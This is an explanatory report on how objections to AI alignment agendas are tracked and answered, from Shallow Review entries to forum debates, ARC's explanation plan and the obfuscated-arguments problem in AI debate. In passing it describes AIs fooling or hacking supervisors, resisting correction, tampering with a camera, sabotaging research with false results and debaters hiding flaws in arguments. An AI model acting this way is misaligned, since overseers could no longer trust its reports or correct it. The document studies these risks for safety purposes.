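The entry on emergent misalignment is typical. It starts with a short description of how training a model on one narrow kind of antisocial behaviour can make it behave badly in general. A "theory of change" then explains how research on this would make AI safer. The next fields classify the general approach and the target case, which is how difficult the researchers assume alignment to be (here, "pessimistic"). The rest of the entry gives two problems from a standard list, some names, two critiques, a funder, an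 estimate of 10 to 50 full-time staff, and 17 papers and posts.

This entry lists two critiques by linked title, with no summary, reply or status. From the title "Emergent Misalignment as Prompt Sensitivity", a reader can guess the objection but can't tell whether anyone has answered it. In other entries, the link is just the critic's surname.

According to the *Methodology* section of Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, the team looked for critiques of a piece of work by searching for LessWrong posts that linked to it, using Google Scholar to find papers that cited it, and searching by hand. They thought technical critiques were somewhat rare and their own coverage was "likely severely lacking". So if an objection isn't in the review, that is weak evidence that nobody has raised it.

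Some entries list objections under a heading other than critiques. The *Weak-to-strong generalization* entry in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists the paper *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* among its outputs. Elsewhere, the same work is listed as both an output and a critique. People who work on an agenda often discover its problems, so someone checking for an objection has to read the outputs as well as the critiques.

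The review records the status of agendas but not of objections. The team moves agendas with no public output during the year to a separate list, and those they know are inactive to the "graveyard". They asked people from most of these agendas whether they had missed anything. Few sources are better for finding out whether an agenda is still active, but a listing in the graveyard doesn't show whether the researchers gave up because of an objection.

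Some critiques have also been listed by mistake. A reader of the 2024 edition pointed out that one listed critique of "guaranteed safe AI", which aims for mathematical guarantees about what a system will do, was a comment by Soares that only summarized the idea. The reader had reported the same mistake in the 2023 edition. In 2025, the entry on AE Studio's research included a critique called "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage". A commenter who described the studio's work as "our work" reported that no such critique existed, that the link was a placeholder, and that a language model had probably made up the critique. The critiques heading in that entry of Arb Research's review is now empty, so readers can't tell that a false objection used to be there.

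### Thirteen numbered problems

The standard list in these entries comes from a 2023 post by the researcher known as davidad, *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*. For each agenda, the team guessed which of his 13 problems it would affect if it succeeded. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* gives the totals.

| No. | Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|---|
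| 1 | Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| 2 | A goal-directed system has reasons to resist correction | 6 |
| 4 | Goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations | 29 |
| 6 | Preventing a catastrophe may take plans too complex for people to understand | 0 |
| 7 | A superintelligence can fool its human supervisors | 26 |
| 8 | A superintelligence can hack the software that supervises it | 13 |

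The 24 agendas under problem 1 are those that might help with it. They have not solved it, and the problem is not an objection to them. The team said in 2024 that problem 6 was largely outside their scope, so the 0 does not prove that everyone has neglected it. The list also represents one view of the field, which the review calls "orthodox". Someone who thinks that present-day misinformation matters more than superintelligence would list different problems.

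The numbers are still useful to a critic. Someone who has found a new way for a model to mislead the people who rate it can go through the 26 agendas linked to problem 7 and check which ones rely on human ratings. None of the other lists makes it as easy to find everything an objection might apply to.

Numbering the problems also makes corrections easier. In the comments on the 2024 edition, one researcher asked the team to remove problem 9 from his entry, and another explained that his work addressed problems 11 and 13. Both comments could be brief because the numbers had stayed the same since davidad's post.

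### One objection in both registers

Constitutional AI is a training method in which an AI model judges answers against a written set of principles, the constitution, so that people don't have to rate each answer. Suppose a reader objects that the model may interpret the principles differently from the people who wrote them, and wants to know whether the objection is already listed.

The objection is already listed in the results of the December critique event. Lorenzo Venieri made the same point there and compared it with human law, where people who interpret a text differently need a judge or jury to decide between them. He rated the objection's importance, if true, at 80 or more out of 100. Two judges gave his critique 6 and 6.5 for accuracy, though one of them thought most of it was trivial. Two other participants wrote a longer critique of the same paper, which mentioned possible technical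 problems, but they said they had not checked whether later work had solved them.

The Shallow Review lists Constitutional AI under "Model specs and constitutions", together with other ways of training a model to follow written rules. The entry gives four critiques, none of which has Constitutional AI in its title. Two are about OpenAI's methods. For a third, *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the entry cites the relevant sections. The entry also links the agenda to davidad's problem 1, the difficulty of specifying values, which is close to the reader's objection but broader.

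The seven questions from the beginning show how much is still missing.

| Question | Critiques from the event | Entry in the yearly review |
|---|---|---|
| Which claim does it attack? | A general point, with no quotation from the paper | Title of the critique only |
| In which version? | The first paper | Not given |
| Who raised it? | Name or pseudonym | Not given, except through the link |
| How serious is it? | Critic's estimate and judges' marks | Not given |
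| Who must reply? | Nobody | Nobody |
| What was the reply? | Judges' comments, but nothing from the authors | Not given |
| What is the status now? | Not given | Not given, though the agenda is active |

The reader learns from the event that somebody has raised the objection, and can use the yearly review to find further reading and people who work in the area. Neither register contains an answer from the people who developed the method. They may well have given one in a later paper, but the reader would have to find it separately. The two entries also don't refer to each other, and AI-Plans isn't in the long list of related indexes on the review's methodology page.

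### How the registers decay

AI-Plans depended on a few people and very little money. Its two funding applications mention gifts of $500 and £4,000, part of which went on prizes. In its launch post, AI-Plans estimated that a compendium of most or all alignment plans would take another week, and the scoring system 15 days. Its earlier application named a health crisis in a key team member as the most likely cause of failure. Because one person's illness could stop the register, it was a poor place to keep the only copy of an objection.

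The Shallow Review has a grant and a larger team, but its workload keeps growing. The number of links rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, partly because the team looked harder. At two hours each, 70 agendas take about 140 hours, not counting the time spent collecting links or the review by outside experts. The team estimates that the field grows by about 20% a year, which would double the work in less than four years. They expect that making the list by hand will eventually stop making sense, even with help from language models.

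In 2025 the team tried to automate some of this work. Their scraping tools missed relevant papers, so they went through the filtered links again by hand. When they asked a language model to revise the categories, the results "weren't very good". Newer models would probably do better, but the invented critique in the AE Studio entry suggests that someone should still open every link.

A less obvious problem is that the review's categories change between editions. In 2024, the main division was between understanding AI systems and controlling them. In 2025, it was between methods that look inside a model and methods that don't. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety says that the team split and merged many agendas, and that the current scheme is specific to the 2025 edition. These changes may have made the new edition easier to read, but a critic who attached an objection to an agenda in 2024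 may find that the agenda has since been split in two or merged with another.

An agenda's name can also change between years and between lists. One researcher's agenda appeared in 2023 as "Social-instinct AGI" and was missing from the 2024 edition until he mentioned it in the comments. The 2025 edition covers the same ideas under "Brainlike-AGI Safety". The work ARC took up after the ELK contest appears as "Formalizing heuristic arguments" in the 2024 edition, "Heuristic explanations" in the 2025 edition, and "Heuristic Arguments" in AISI's list. Anyone looking for objections to it should search for all three names, and then for papers that cite *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, since a paper's title doesn't change.

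## Finding the replies in forum posts and comment threads

When a register has no answer from the researchers to an objection, they may still have replied on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, in a comment under the criticism or in a separate post.

### What the forums keep

A critic can write a post, which has its own title and address, or comment on someone else's. Only members can post on the Alignment Forum, but their posts also appear on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can comment. Authors often also post a copy on their organisation's website or on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Comments on the EA Forum copy don't appear on LessWrong.

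| Feature | What it preserves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Post | The objection in the critic's words, with a date and an address | Whether anyone answered it |
| Comment | A reply next to the criticism, often from the person criticized | A title that people can search for |
| "Mentioned in" list under a post | Links from later posts on the same site | Whether the later post agrees |
| Tag | Posts on the same topic | Which posts answer each other |
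| Author's edit | The author's latest view | The earlier wording, unless the author marks the change |
| Yearly Review | A second judgement, at least a year later | A status for each claim in the post |

In the yearly Review, LessWrong users nominate older posts, review them and vote on how well they have held up. Each post gets one score, even if it makes 40 claims. Comments also have an agreement score, which is the nearest thing on the site to a status. But it only shows how readers voted, and votes cast before a good reply still count after it.

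Nobody has to reply to a forum post or comment. In one thread, users argued over whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), should still answer a researcher's questions after publishing more than a million words.

### A numbered list and a numbered reply

Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin* (June 2022) gives 43 numbered reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, will kill everyone. The numbers let critics specify which reason they meant. Yudkowsky had found that people wanted to hear different points first, so he gave up on a good order and published what he called "a poorly organized list of individual rants".

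Paul Christiano, who then led ARC, replied two weeks later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He had worked on several of the approaches Yudkowsky attacked, and he responded to at least three of the items.

In item 3, Yudkowsky argues that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", because a failure in a dangerously capable system would leave nobody to try again. Christiano objected that Yudkowsky often slides from this to the stronger claim that researchers can't learn from failures before the critical try. Christiano thinks they can learn a lot from weaker systems. Both could be right about item 3 as written, since they dispute how much follows from it.

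Item 30 is about plans to have an AGI produce something that would make the world safe, such as a solution to alignment. Yudkowsky argues that people couldn't check any output powerful enough to do this. Christiano replied that in almost every area of research, checking an answer is much easier than finding one.

Item 35 is about setting AI systems against each other, which Yudkowsky thinks will fail once they are clever enough to cooperate. Christiano, who had helped propose such a method, answered that these methods needn't rely on the systems wanting to compete, because training can select systems that compete.

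Christiano warned that he was mostly stating his disagreements without arguing for them. The replies to items 30 and 35 are therefore worth recording, but both items should stay open.

The two lists are also numbered differently. In item 22 of his list, Yudkowsky argues that general intelligence has a fairly simple core. In item 22 of his own, Christiano suggested that AI could make human work on alignment obsolete while remaining worse than people in many ways. He later agreed in a comment that this was wrong, though he still thought AI's contribution might be large compared with people's. Someone who reads only the post could easily miss this concession, and someone who finds the comment through a search could think it refers to Yudkowsky's item 22.

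The argument then spread to other pages. A user linked to Christiano's reply on the EA Forum, where it could collect separate comments. For the 2022 Review, another user posted *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, which treats the two men as representatives of opposing camps in a continuing debate and has its own comments. In September 2024, more than two years after the original list, Noosphere89 turned an old comment on that list into a full post, *My disagreements with "AGI ruin"*. The post is easier to find than the comment, but it is on a separate page.

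### Naming the people criticized

In July 2022, Soares criticized about a dozen plans in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* and named the people behind most of them. His main complaint was that they ignored the "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly carry over to situations far outside its training while its good behaviour does not.

One of the agendas he criticized was ELK. Suppose a reporter has followed an AI's thinking throughout training. The AI then starts to gain abilities by some route other than gradient descent, much as people gained modern technology through culture rather than genes. Gradient descent may now be too slow to correct the AI, and the reporter may be unable to interpret the AI's new concepts. A reporter capable enough to keep up would also need to be aligned.

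Christiano replied that Soares's objection seemed to amount to saying that ELK might be unsolvable, and that the discussion was too vague to be helpful. He added that Soares could reasonably say the same about ARC's hopes of solving it. Soares hadn't shown a particular training strategy failing in a particular world, as ARC's contest would have required. His objection is still open, but it's hard to say what reply would close it.

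Christiano did settle a side argument with John Wentworth, another researcher whom Soares had discussed. Wentworth had accused him of assuming that stating the problem precisely was not the hard part. Christiano explained that he wanted examples of the difficulty and an account of how it would make particular approaches fail, and that by "concrete" he didn't mean "formalized". Wentworth replied that he basically accepted this, and his short comment is the only record that the objection was answered.

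Most of the other replies corrected Soares's account of people's work. He had written most of his criticism as dialogues with imaginary versions of the researchers, and admitted that they probably wouldn't endorse what he had them say. He had shown drafts to a few of them, but this took so long that he didn't ask the rest. Wentworth said he didn't spend most of his time on the project Soares attributed to him. An author of the paper on truthful AI said they had never offered truthfulness as a complete plan for alignment. On the definitions used here, that reply answers Soares's objection, at least against the paper.

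Rohin Shah, by contrast, agreed that his plans didn't deal with a sharp left turn, but said he thought one was unlikely. The remaining dispute is therefore a factual one about how likely a sharp left turn is. Soares had also rejected Eric Drexler's idea of splitting AI into separate services. Drexler doesn't seem to have replied, though another user complained that people at MIRI kept misrepresenting him.

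One commenter argued that critics should quote what people have published, so that readers can judge the reasoning even if the critic has misunderstood the person. Quotes would also have shown readers which claim Soares was attacking, and which version of it. These details matter more once other people repeat an argument. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, for example, cites Soares in arguing that an AI research assistant might speed up building AGI more than aligning it. Readers who first meet one of his arguments through such a citation have to go back to his posts to find the replies.

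### ARC's plan to explain neural networks

A later exchange about ARC is easier to follow because the critic had worked there and ARC links to his objections from its website.

ARC wants to predict what a neural network will do by analysing how it works. Tests alone can't rule out that a model behaves well only when its input looks like a test. ARC's method must therefore never rely on the assumption that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it avoids this assumption.

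ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) explains the rule with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Some have an even number of prime factors and the rest an odd number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds 520 of the even kind and 480 of the odd kind, a surplus of 40. An estimate by sampling treats the unchecked numbers as similar, which gives a surplus of 40/1,000, or 4%. A mechanistic estimate starts from an argument that the two kinds should be equally common and counts the surplus of 40 only for the numbers checked, which gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.000004%.

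Such an estimate can be badly wrong. ARC thinks that when this happens, there is always a structural reason, which someone could find and give to the estimator. The plan for a neural network has four steps.

1. Watch the network during training and identify structure as it forms.
2. Give this structure to the estimator as advice.
3. Estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe.
4. Train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

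Christiano returned to ARC as executive director. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he says ARC's plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour was, and he gives this less than even odds.

### The obstacles

On its website, ARC recommends three posts by a former researcher, David Matolcsi, for readers who want to understand the objections to its plan. He worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. Soon after joining, he offered to write publicly about ARC's plans and the obstacles to them, but he kept putting it off because he could never describe the plans in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu. As a result, objections that ARC had discussed internally reached the public only after he left.

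His 2025 post on finding explanations begins with ARC's belief that every surprising mathematical fact has a fairly short explanation. In a footnote, he gives a possible counterexample, the Hadamard conjecture. It states that for every multiple of four there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC's staff couldn't find a simple argument for it. ARC therefore had to believe either that the conjecture was false or that everyone had missed the explanation.

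Matolcsi was more worried about what he called empirical regularities. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because those words appeared together in its training data. Nothing inside the network explains why, so the method has to accept some facts without explanation. But if it can also accept that the model behaves nicely when asked to, a deceptive model would pass. ARC needed a way to treat the two cases differently.

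In 2025 its idea was to score explanations by how much of what mattered they explained, and let an automatic search improve the score within a fixed computing budget. Matolcsi objected that the search might use the budget on the wrong things. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity connects them. If finding the connection improved the score, the search might rediscover Newton's theory before it looked for deception. This could take arbitrarily more compute than training the model did.

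Models also use tools and interact with people, which makes their behavior harder to explain. To explain why a model's programs work, for example, you have to explain the software that runs them. ARC answered that the explanation need only include what the model itself knows, but Matolcsi never understood how that could explain what really happens and not just what the model believes.

Explanations can also rely on goals. People expect to find food in a shop without knowing how the deliveries work, because the staff are competent and want to stock the shelves. By the same reasoning, a competent AI whose goal is to show a diamond on camera will show one, whether it protects the diamond or tampers with the camera. Some reliance on goals seems unavoidable in a world full of people and AI systems, but Matolcsi didn't know how much was safe.

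He put the chance that the ambitious plan would work at roughly zero, and reported that his former colleagues usually said 10–20%.

### The answers in 2025 and 2026

A researcher still at ARC replied that the best reason for the work was a nearer goal, a formal theory of explanations that people could convincingly apply to neural networks. Matolcsi answered that even this would probably require solving the problem of empirical regularities. After discussing it with others, the researcher agreed that no realistic use in alignment could avoid the problem, and that ARC should probably work on it in parallel.

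Another commenter suggested generating the model's inputs with a second network instead of using real data, which would make the question purely mathematical. Matolcsi replied that the second network would have learned from real data, so someone would have to explain that network too.

In 2026 Christiano added a long comment. He thought ARC now had much clearer answers to most of Matolcsi's questions, though he didn't know whether Matolcsi would find them more comforting.

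ARC previously expected to leave some facts about computation unexplained, such as "a queen is worth nine pawns" in a chess program. It now aims to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system, and to accept facts without explanation only when they describe data from outside. It also prefers simple facts. "Obama follows Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model, whereas "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts shouldn't select it.

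The problem of how to divide up the search has also changed. In 2025 ARC imagined an estimator G(X|π), which estimates a quantity X using an explanation π. It now imagines a family of estimators Gₘ(X|π), where m is the computing budget. For a network with a trillion parameters, π would also have roughly a trillion, and the same π would help with typical questions about the network. π would leave out unstructured details, which the estimator would handle by using a larger m. Christiano concedes that ARC still has to decide which facts about the outside world to include.

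| Matolcsi's objection | Christiano's answer in 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Some facts have no explanation inside the network | Accept only facts about the data, and prefer simple ones | Narrowed |
| The search may explain the wrong things | Explain the network's whole structure | Moot, because ARC changed this part of the plan |
| Behaviour depends on outside tools | Learn facts about the tools from data | Open |
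| The AI may build or hire other agents | Agrees, and offers no guarantee about the new agents | Conceded |
| Some true statements may have no simple explanation | None in the comment | Open |

The statuses are judgements based on this report's definitions, and neither side has agreed to them. Matolcsi thanked Christiano for the update but said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond usefully. ARC therefore made the last substantive reply, but it did not persuade Matolcsi.

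These answers are public, but most of them describe what ARC hopes to build. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) set the goal of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows. ARC has since published an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network more efficiently than sampling, on average over networks with random weights. It has launched a public contest to improve on its algorithms for such networks. But a trained network's weights are not random, and Christiano acknowledged under *Returning to ARC* that ARC could not yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks.

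*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, on ARC's own site, is less confident about some of the same points than Christiano's comment, in which he wrote that he felt "pretty good" about handling real-world data. It warns that Matolcsi's posts predate much of what ARC now considers central. It also says that ARC has spent very little time on real-world data, though the problem has become a series of bounded technical questions, and that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning structure into advice. Its author writes that he can't begin to describe how ARC would detect when a model does well "for the right reasons", which is a separate part of the plan.

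The dispute may be settled soon. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says he thinks that if the plan fails, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its staff's work obsolete. He estimates that its work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

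### Quick to answer, hard to find

Threads are good for clearing up misunderstandings that would take months to resolve in a journal. Christiano wrote that existing alignment methods had a 20–30% chance of breaking down before AI became broadly superhuman. A commenter objected that this made no sense, because the methods were already failing on current models. Christiano explained that by "break down" he meant that people could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. The commenter replied that this cleared up most of the confusion, then raised a narrower objection about which methods the field actually uses.

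Critics of the forums say that whether people get a reply depends on who they are. A commenter in 2022 complained that Yudkowsky's writing left everyone except well-known figures such as Christiano feeling that they should keep quiet. The replies under *Returning to ARC* give this mixed support. Christiano answered detailed questions about chess programs from a user who doesn't appear to have been well known. He doesn't seem to have answered a long argument that alignment depends on what people want in a given situation, and that this can't be determined from a network's calculations. Nor did he answer questions about models that keep learning after release. His lack of time could explain this as well as the commenters' lack of standing.

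The stronger complaint is that replies are hard to find. A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, ARC's earlier account of its plan, had already objected that no results yet justified building so much on heuristic explanations. To find ARC's current answer, a reader has to check Matolcsi's post, the comments from 2025 and 2026, *Returning to ARC* and ARC's website.

The LessWrong copy of a criticism is usually the best place to start, because it tends to have the most comments. Searching that page for the criticized researchers' names will find any replies they left there. If there are none, the "Mentioned in" list may lead to a reply in a separate post, and the researchers' newest post may show that they have since changed the plan.

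## Following one objection from 2020 to 2026: obfuscated arguments in AI debate

Some objections draw replies in papers as well as in comment threads, and a reader has to check both to learn where the objection stands. One such objection is to AI safety via debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 for training AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to check. One AI gives an answer and a second AI attacks it. A person then decides which AI is right, and training rewards the winner.

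In a debate, the human judge decides only a small piece of the argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large change to a program. A second AI claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the function step by step. The second disputes a step that calls a software library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the installed version differs from the documented one, so the judge only has to look up a version number.

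The 2018 proposal included a proof that a judge with limited computing time can decide any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater can always find the flaw in a liar's argument.

### A flaw that neither side can find

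In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano's *Debate update* described experiments in which people played the debaters and the judge. The questions were about physics, such as how a ball on a string would move. The researchers found several ways to cheat and changed the rules to stop most of them. One trick was to use an ambiguous word and choose its meaning later. Their remedy for AI debaters was cross-examination, which saves a copy of the debater when it makes a statement and lets the opponent question that copy later.

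Researchers studying AI debate had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments that reach a false conclusion but contain very few flaws. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

Suppose a dishonest debater gives an argument with 100 steps, all of which must be right for the conclusion to hold, and one is wrong. The honest debater doesn't know which one, so the best they can do is pick a step at random for the judge to check, which finds the flaw 1% of the time. The judge would have to check 95 steps to have a 95% chance of finding it, and debate was supposed to make that much checking unnecessary.

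The judge can't simply distrust long arguments either. Suppose an honest debater gives a 100-step argument and every step is right. The dishonest opponent can say, "Each step has a 1% chance of being wrong. I don't know which ones are wrong, but I doubt that all 100 are right." The honest debater said almost the same thing in the first case. If the judge checks one step at random, it is certain to be right in the honest argument and has a 99% chance of being right in the dishonest one.

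Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors would take far more computing than the debaters have. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X, and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but would have to factor the number to say which. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to work, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that a proof of the quick test is much easier to check than a search for factors. They found honest and dishonest arguments about physics harder to tell apart. The honest ones were long too, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favour the right side.

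They didn't claim to have discovered the general problem, which Irving and others had raised years earlier. They added the finding that people could regularly build such arguments in ordinary language. They concluded that a judge could trust an argument only if random checks would expose it if it were wrong, either because it was short or because its conclusion could be wrong only if it contained many flaws.

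### Writing out the whole argument

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced the first formal answer, doubly-efficient debate, in 2023. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a forum post about that work, gives the basic version in three steps.

1. The first AI writes out every step of its reasoning, and predicts what a person would say wherever the reasoning calls for human judgement.
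2. The second AI points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question.

For example, a researcher might ask an AI to review the studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out those with clear methodological flaws. The AI has to predict hundreds of human judgements about which flaws are clear, but a person has to make at most one of those judgements. The honest debater needs only slightly more computing than the task itself, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited resources.

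Obfuscation fails here because every step is small enough for the honest debater to check, so it can go through them all and find the wrong one. But the first AI must write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge. A trained model may answer quickly by using patterns learned from an enormous amount of text, and writing out the justification for those patterns could take about as many steps as there were words in the text.

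The obfuscated arguments objection also applies to recursive debate, in which the first AI writes its argument in large steps and expands only the one that the second AI disputes. This can save a lot of work. If an argument has 1,000 large steps and each expands into 1,000 small ones, the first AI writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. But it may be that neither debater knows whether a given large step is right. If the first AI guesses the answers to all of them and gets exactly one wrong, the second AI has to expand every step to find the error.

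The post suggests letting the second AI test the first on related problems, to see whether it can solve problems of that kind. This works in some of the post's examples and fails in others.

### Asking for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, from 2025, no longer requires the honest side to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) describe the moves in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a forum post that accompanied the paper, and call the prover Alice and the estimator Bob.

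1. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. His estimates may depend on the answers to earlier subclaims.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and they repeat the process.

In each round, the judge looks at whether Bob's new estimates fit his previous one. If they conflict in the direction Alice predicted, she gains a reward proportional to rᵏ, where k is the number of the round and r is a fixed number greater than 2. If she predicted wrongly, she loses the same amount. In the last round, a person decides whether the remaining claim is true, and Alice wins or loses according to how far off Bob's estimate was. Bob's reward is always the opposite of Alice's. (The paper numbers the rounds backwards and uses an r below 1, but there too the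 stakes are highest at the end.)

This protects Bob in the 100-step argument. For simplicity, suppose Alice presents all 100 steps as subclaims in the last round. Bob knows one is wrong and gives each step a 99% chance of being right. Alice has to say where he is mistaken, but she doesn't know where the flaw is either. If she picks a step and says 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so on average she gains nothing. She does no better by saying it is too high.

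Bob's estimates must also fit his belief that the conclusion is false. They can if he lowers his estimate for the remaining steps each time a step turns out to be right, until he gives the last step no chance if the other 99 were right. Each step still has a 99% chance of being right overall, but the chance that all of them are right is zero.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the protocol is sound and complete. **Soundness** means that whatever a dishonest Alice does, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward close to zero and needs computing power comparable to hers. **Completeness** means that an honest Alice is rewarded if she has an argument of the right kind. She may lose several early rounds if Bob lies consistently, but the growing stakes make up for this. If r is 3, the stakes in the first four rounds are 3, 9, 27 and 81. If she loses the first three in full, she is down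 39, but she more than recovers this in the fourth, when the truth finally contradicts Bob's lies.

The soundness proof describes a procedure that would produce a good strategy for Bob. This shows that such a strategy exists, but nobody could run the procedure because it requires the right answers in advance, so training would have to find the strategy some other way. The computation Bob needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so a real debate would have to reach the 100 steps through several rounds with a few subclaims each.

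### Which arguments are stable

Completeness requires Alice's argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims can't change the conclusion much. Otherwise Bob could lie about the conclusion while being only slightly wrong about each subclaim, and Alice would gain almost nothing by catching him.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a claim that counts as true if most published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them qualify. A majority is 50, so if her conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 don't qualify. This argument is stable because if Bob's estimate for each paper is off by one percentage point, the resulting error in the conclusion is at most about four points.

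The 100-step argument isn't stable, because a single wrong step ruins it. If each estimate is off by one point, the conclusion can be off by 100 points. The argument from published papers isn't always stable either. If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers qualify, one bad paper would overturn the majority.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an honest Alice who has only an unstable argument will lose under their protocol. They call this erring on the side of safety, because the protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments of this kind. They also show that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports each judgement, but they leave open how a judge would establish in general that the evidence is independent.

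### The argument about what had been solved

The forum post announced a protocol in which Alice should always tell the truth at equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy. According to the post, the work "does not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice".

Barnes replied in the comments that she was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments were a problem. She found the word "avoiding" in the paper's title a bit misleading and believed the next version would have a different title. Irving answered, "I agree with this!", without mentioning the title. Jacob Pfau, who worked with Irving at AISI, asked her to explain, since he thought most people who knew about the problem ought to learn a lot from the result.

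Barnes replied that the protocol didn't solve the examples in the original post. She had always thought of the problem as one of completeness. Nobody had denied that a judge could avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but it was hard to do that without also rejecting honest arguments that looked the same.

Both sides are partly right, because the 2020 post contains two objections. The first is that a dishonest debater can often hide a flaw in an argument without being caught, and the 2025 protocol does answer this. The second is that the judge can't tell certain honest arguments from dishonest ones, and the protocol rejects both kinds rather than telling them apart. The post summarizes the problem as "We can't see a way to distinguish" the two kinds of argument, which supports Barnes's reading.

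The second objection matters more if people often need unstable arguments. Barnes acknowledged that the honest players in her experiments might have found more stable arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence. She also hoped for a protocol for identifying when debaters could find a flaw if there was one. For example, mathematicians can often see quickly that a proposed lemma is false, so their failure to find a flaw in a long proof is some evidence that it is sound.

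Irving thought the experiments since the original work had been too weak to detect the problem. He hoped for more human debates and for datasets that test for obfuscation. Barnes wanted experiments to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question, and to require that debate reach the right answer very reliably, not just beat another method by a statistically significant margin.

A user called Gurkenglas also asked in the thread what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving replied that the two were supposed to have the same abilities, as two copies of one model would, and that the proof needed some guarantee that "B knows what A knows". The paper hadn't stated this assumption clearly, and Irving suggested that he and his co-authors had worked with it for so long that they forgot to.

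### The blank box in the safety case

AISI researchers had already recorded some of these gaps before the paper appeared. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. They set out what the company would have to show to argue that debate training had made the agent honest enough. They list "no obfuscated arguments" among their key assumptions and number each piece of evidence (E) and each defeater (D).

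| Label | Evidence needed, or possible defeater | State in the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| E4.3 | A proof that debate gives nearly the same results as checking every branch of the argument | Required, with hopes for the forthcoming prover-estimator protocol |
| E5.5 | Evidence that small errors won't change the result | Blank |
| D5.4 | Some truths may rest on experience that no step-by-step argument can convey | Especially plausible for AI research |
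| D5.5 | A debater may define a term differently in different subclaims | Prover-estimator debate doesn't prevent this |

This record is better than the comment thread at showing which part of the argument fails if an item remains unfilled. Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence box for the stability claim blank because they are "not yet sure how to support" it. They consider stability necessary for a useful protocol but perhaps not for a safe one, since prover-estimator debate should give no answer when an argument is unstable.

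The last row concerns shifting definitions, a problem that Barnes and Christiano dealt with in 2020 through cross-examination. Prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination, so the objection applies again. Buhl and colleagues hope that future protocols will combine prover-estimator debate with cross-examination.

They also review the experiments up to 2025. In these experiments, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but this improvement didn't carry over to debates where debaters and judges had much the same information.

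### A corrected theorem and a proof of the limit

The next version of the prover-estimator paper, dated July 23, 2026, has the same title and abstract, so the change Barnes expected didn't happen. But it has three new authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who found and fixed an error in the main theorem, according to a footnote.

The error was in the definition of stability. The first version considered small changes in conditional probabilities (the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to earlier ones), while the corrected version considers small changes in each subclaim's overall probability. When errors cluster, a small change in the overall probabilities can accompany a large change in the conditional ones. For example, Bob might say that 17 of the papers are almost certainly fine, but that if one of them is bad, all 17 are. This barely changes the probability that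 any given paper is fine, but it greatly changes the probability that a paper is fine given that another is bad.

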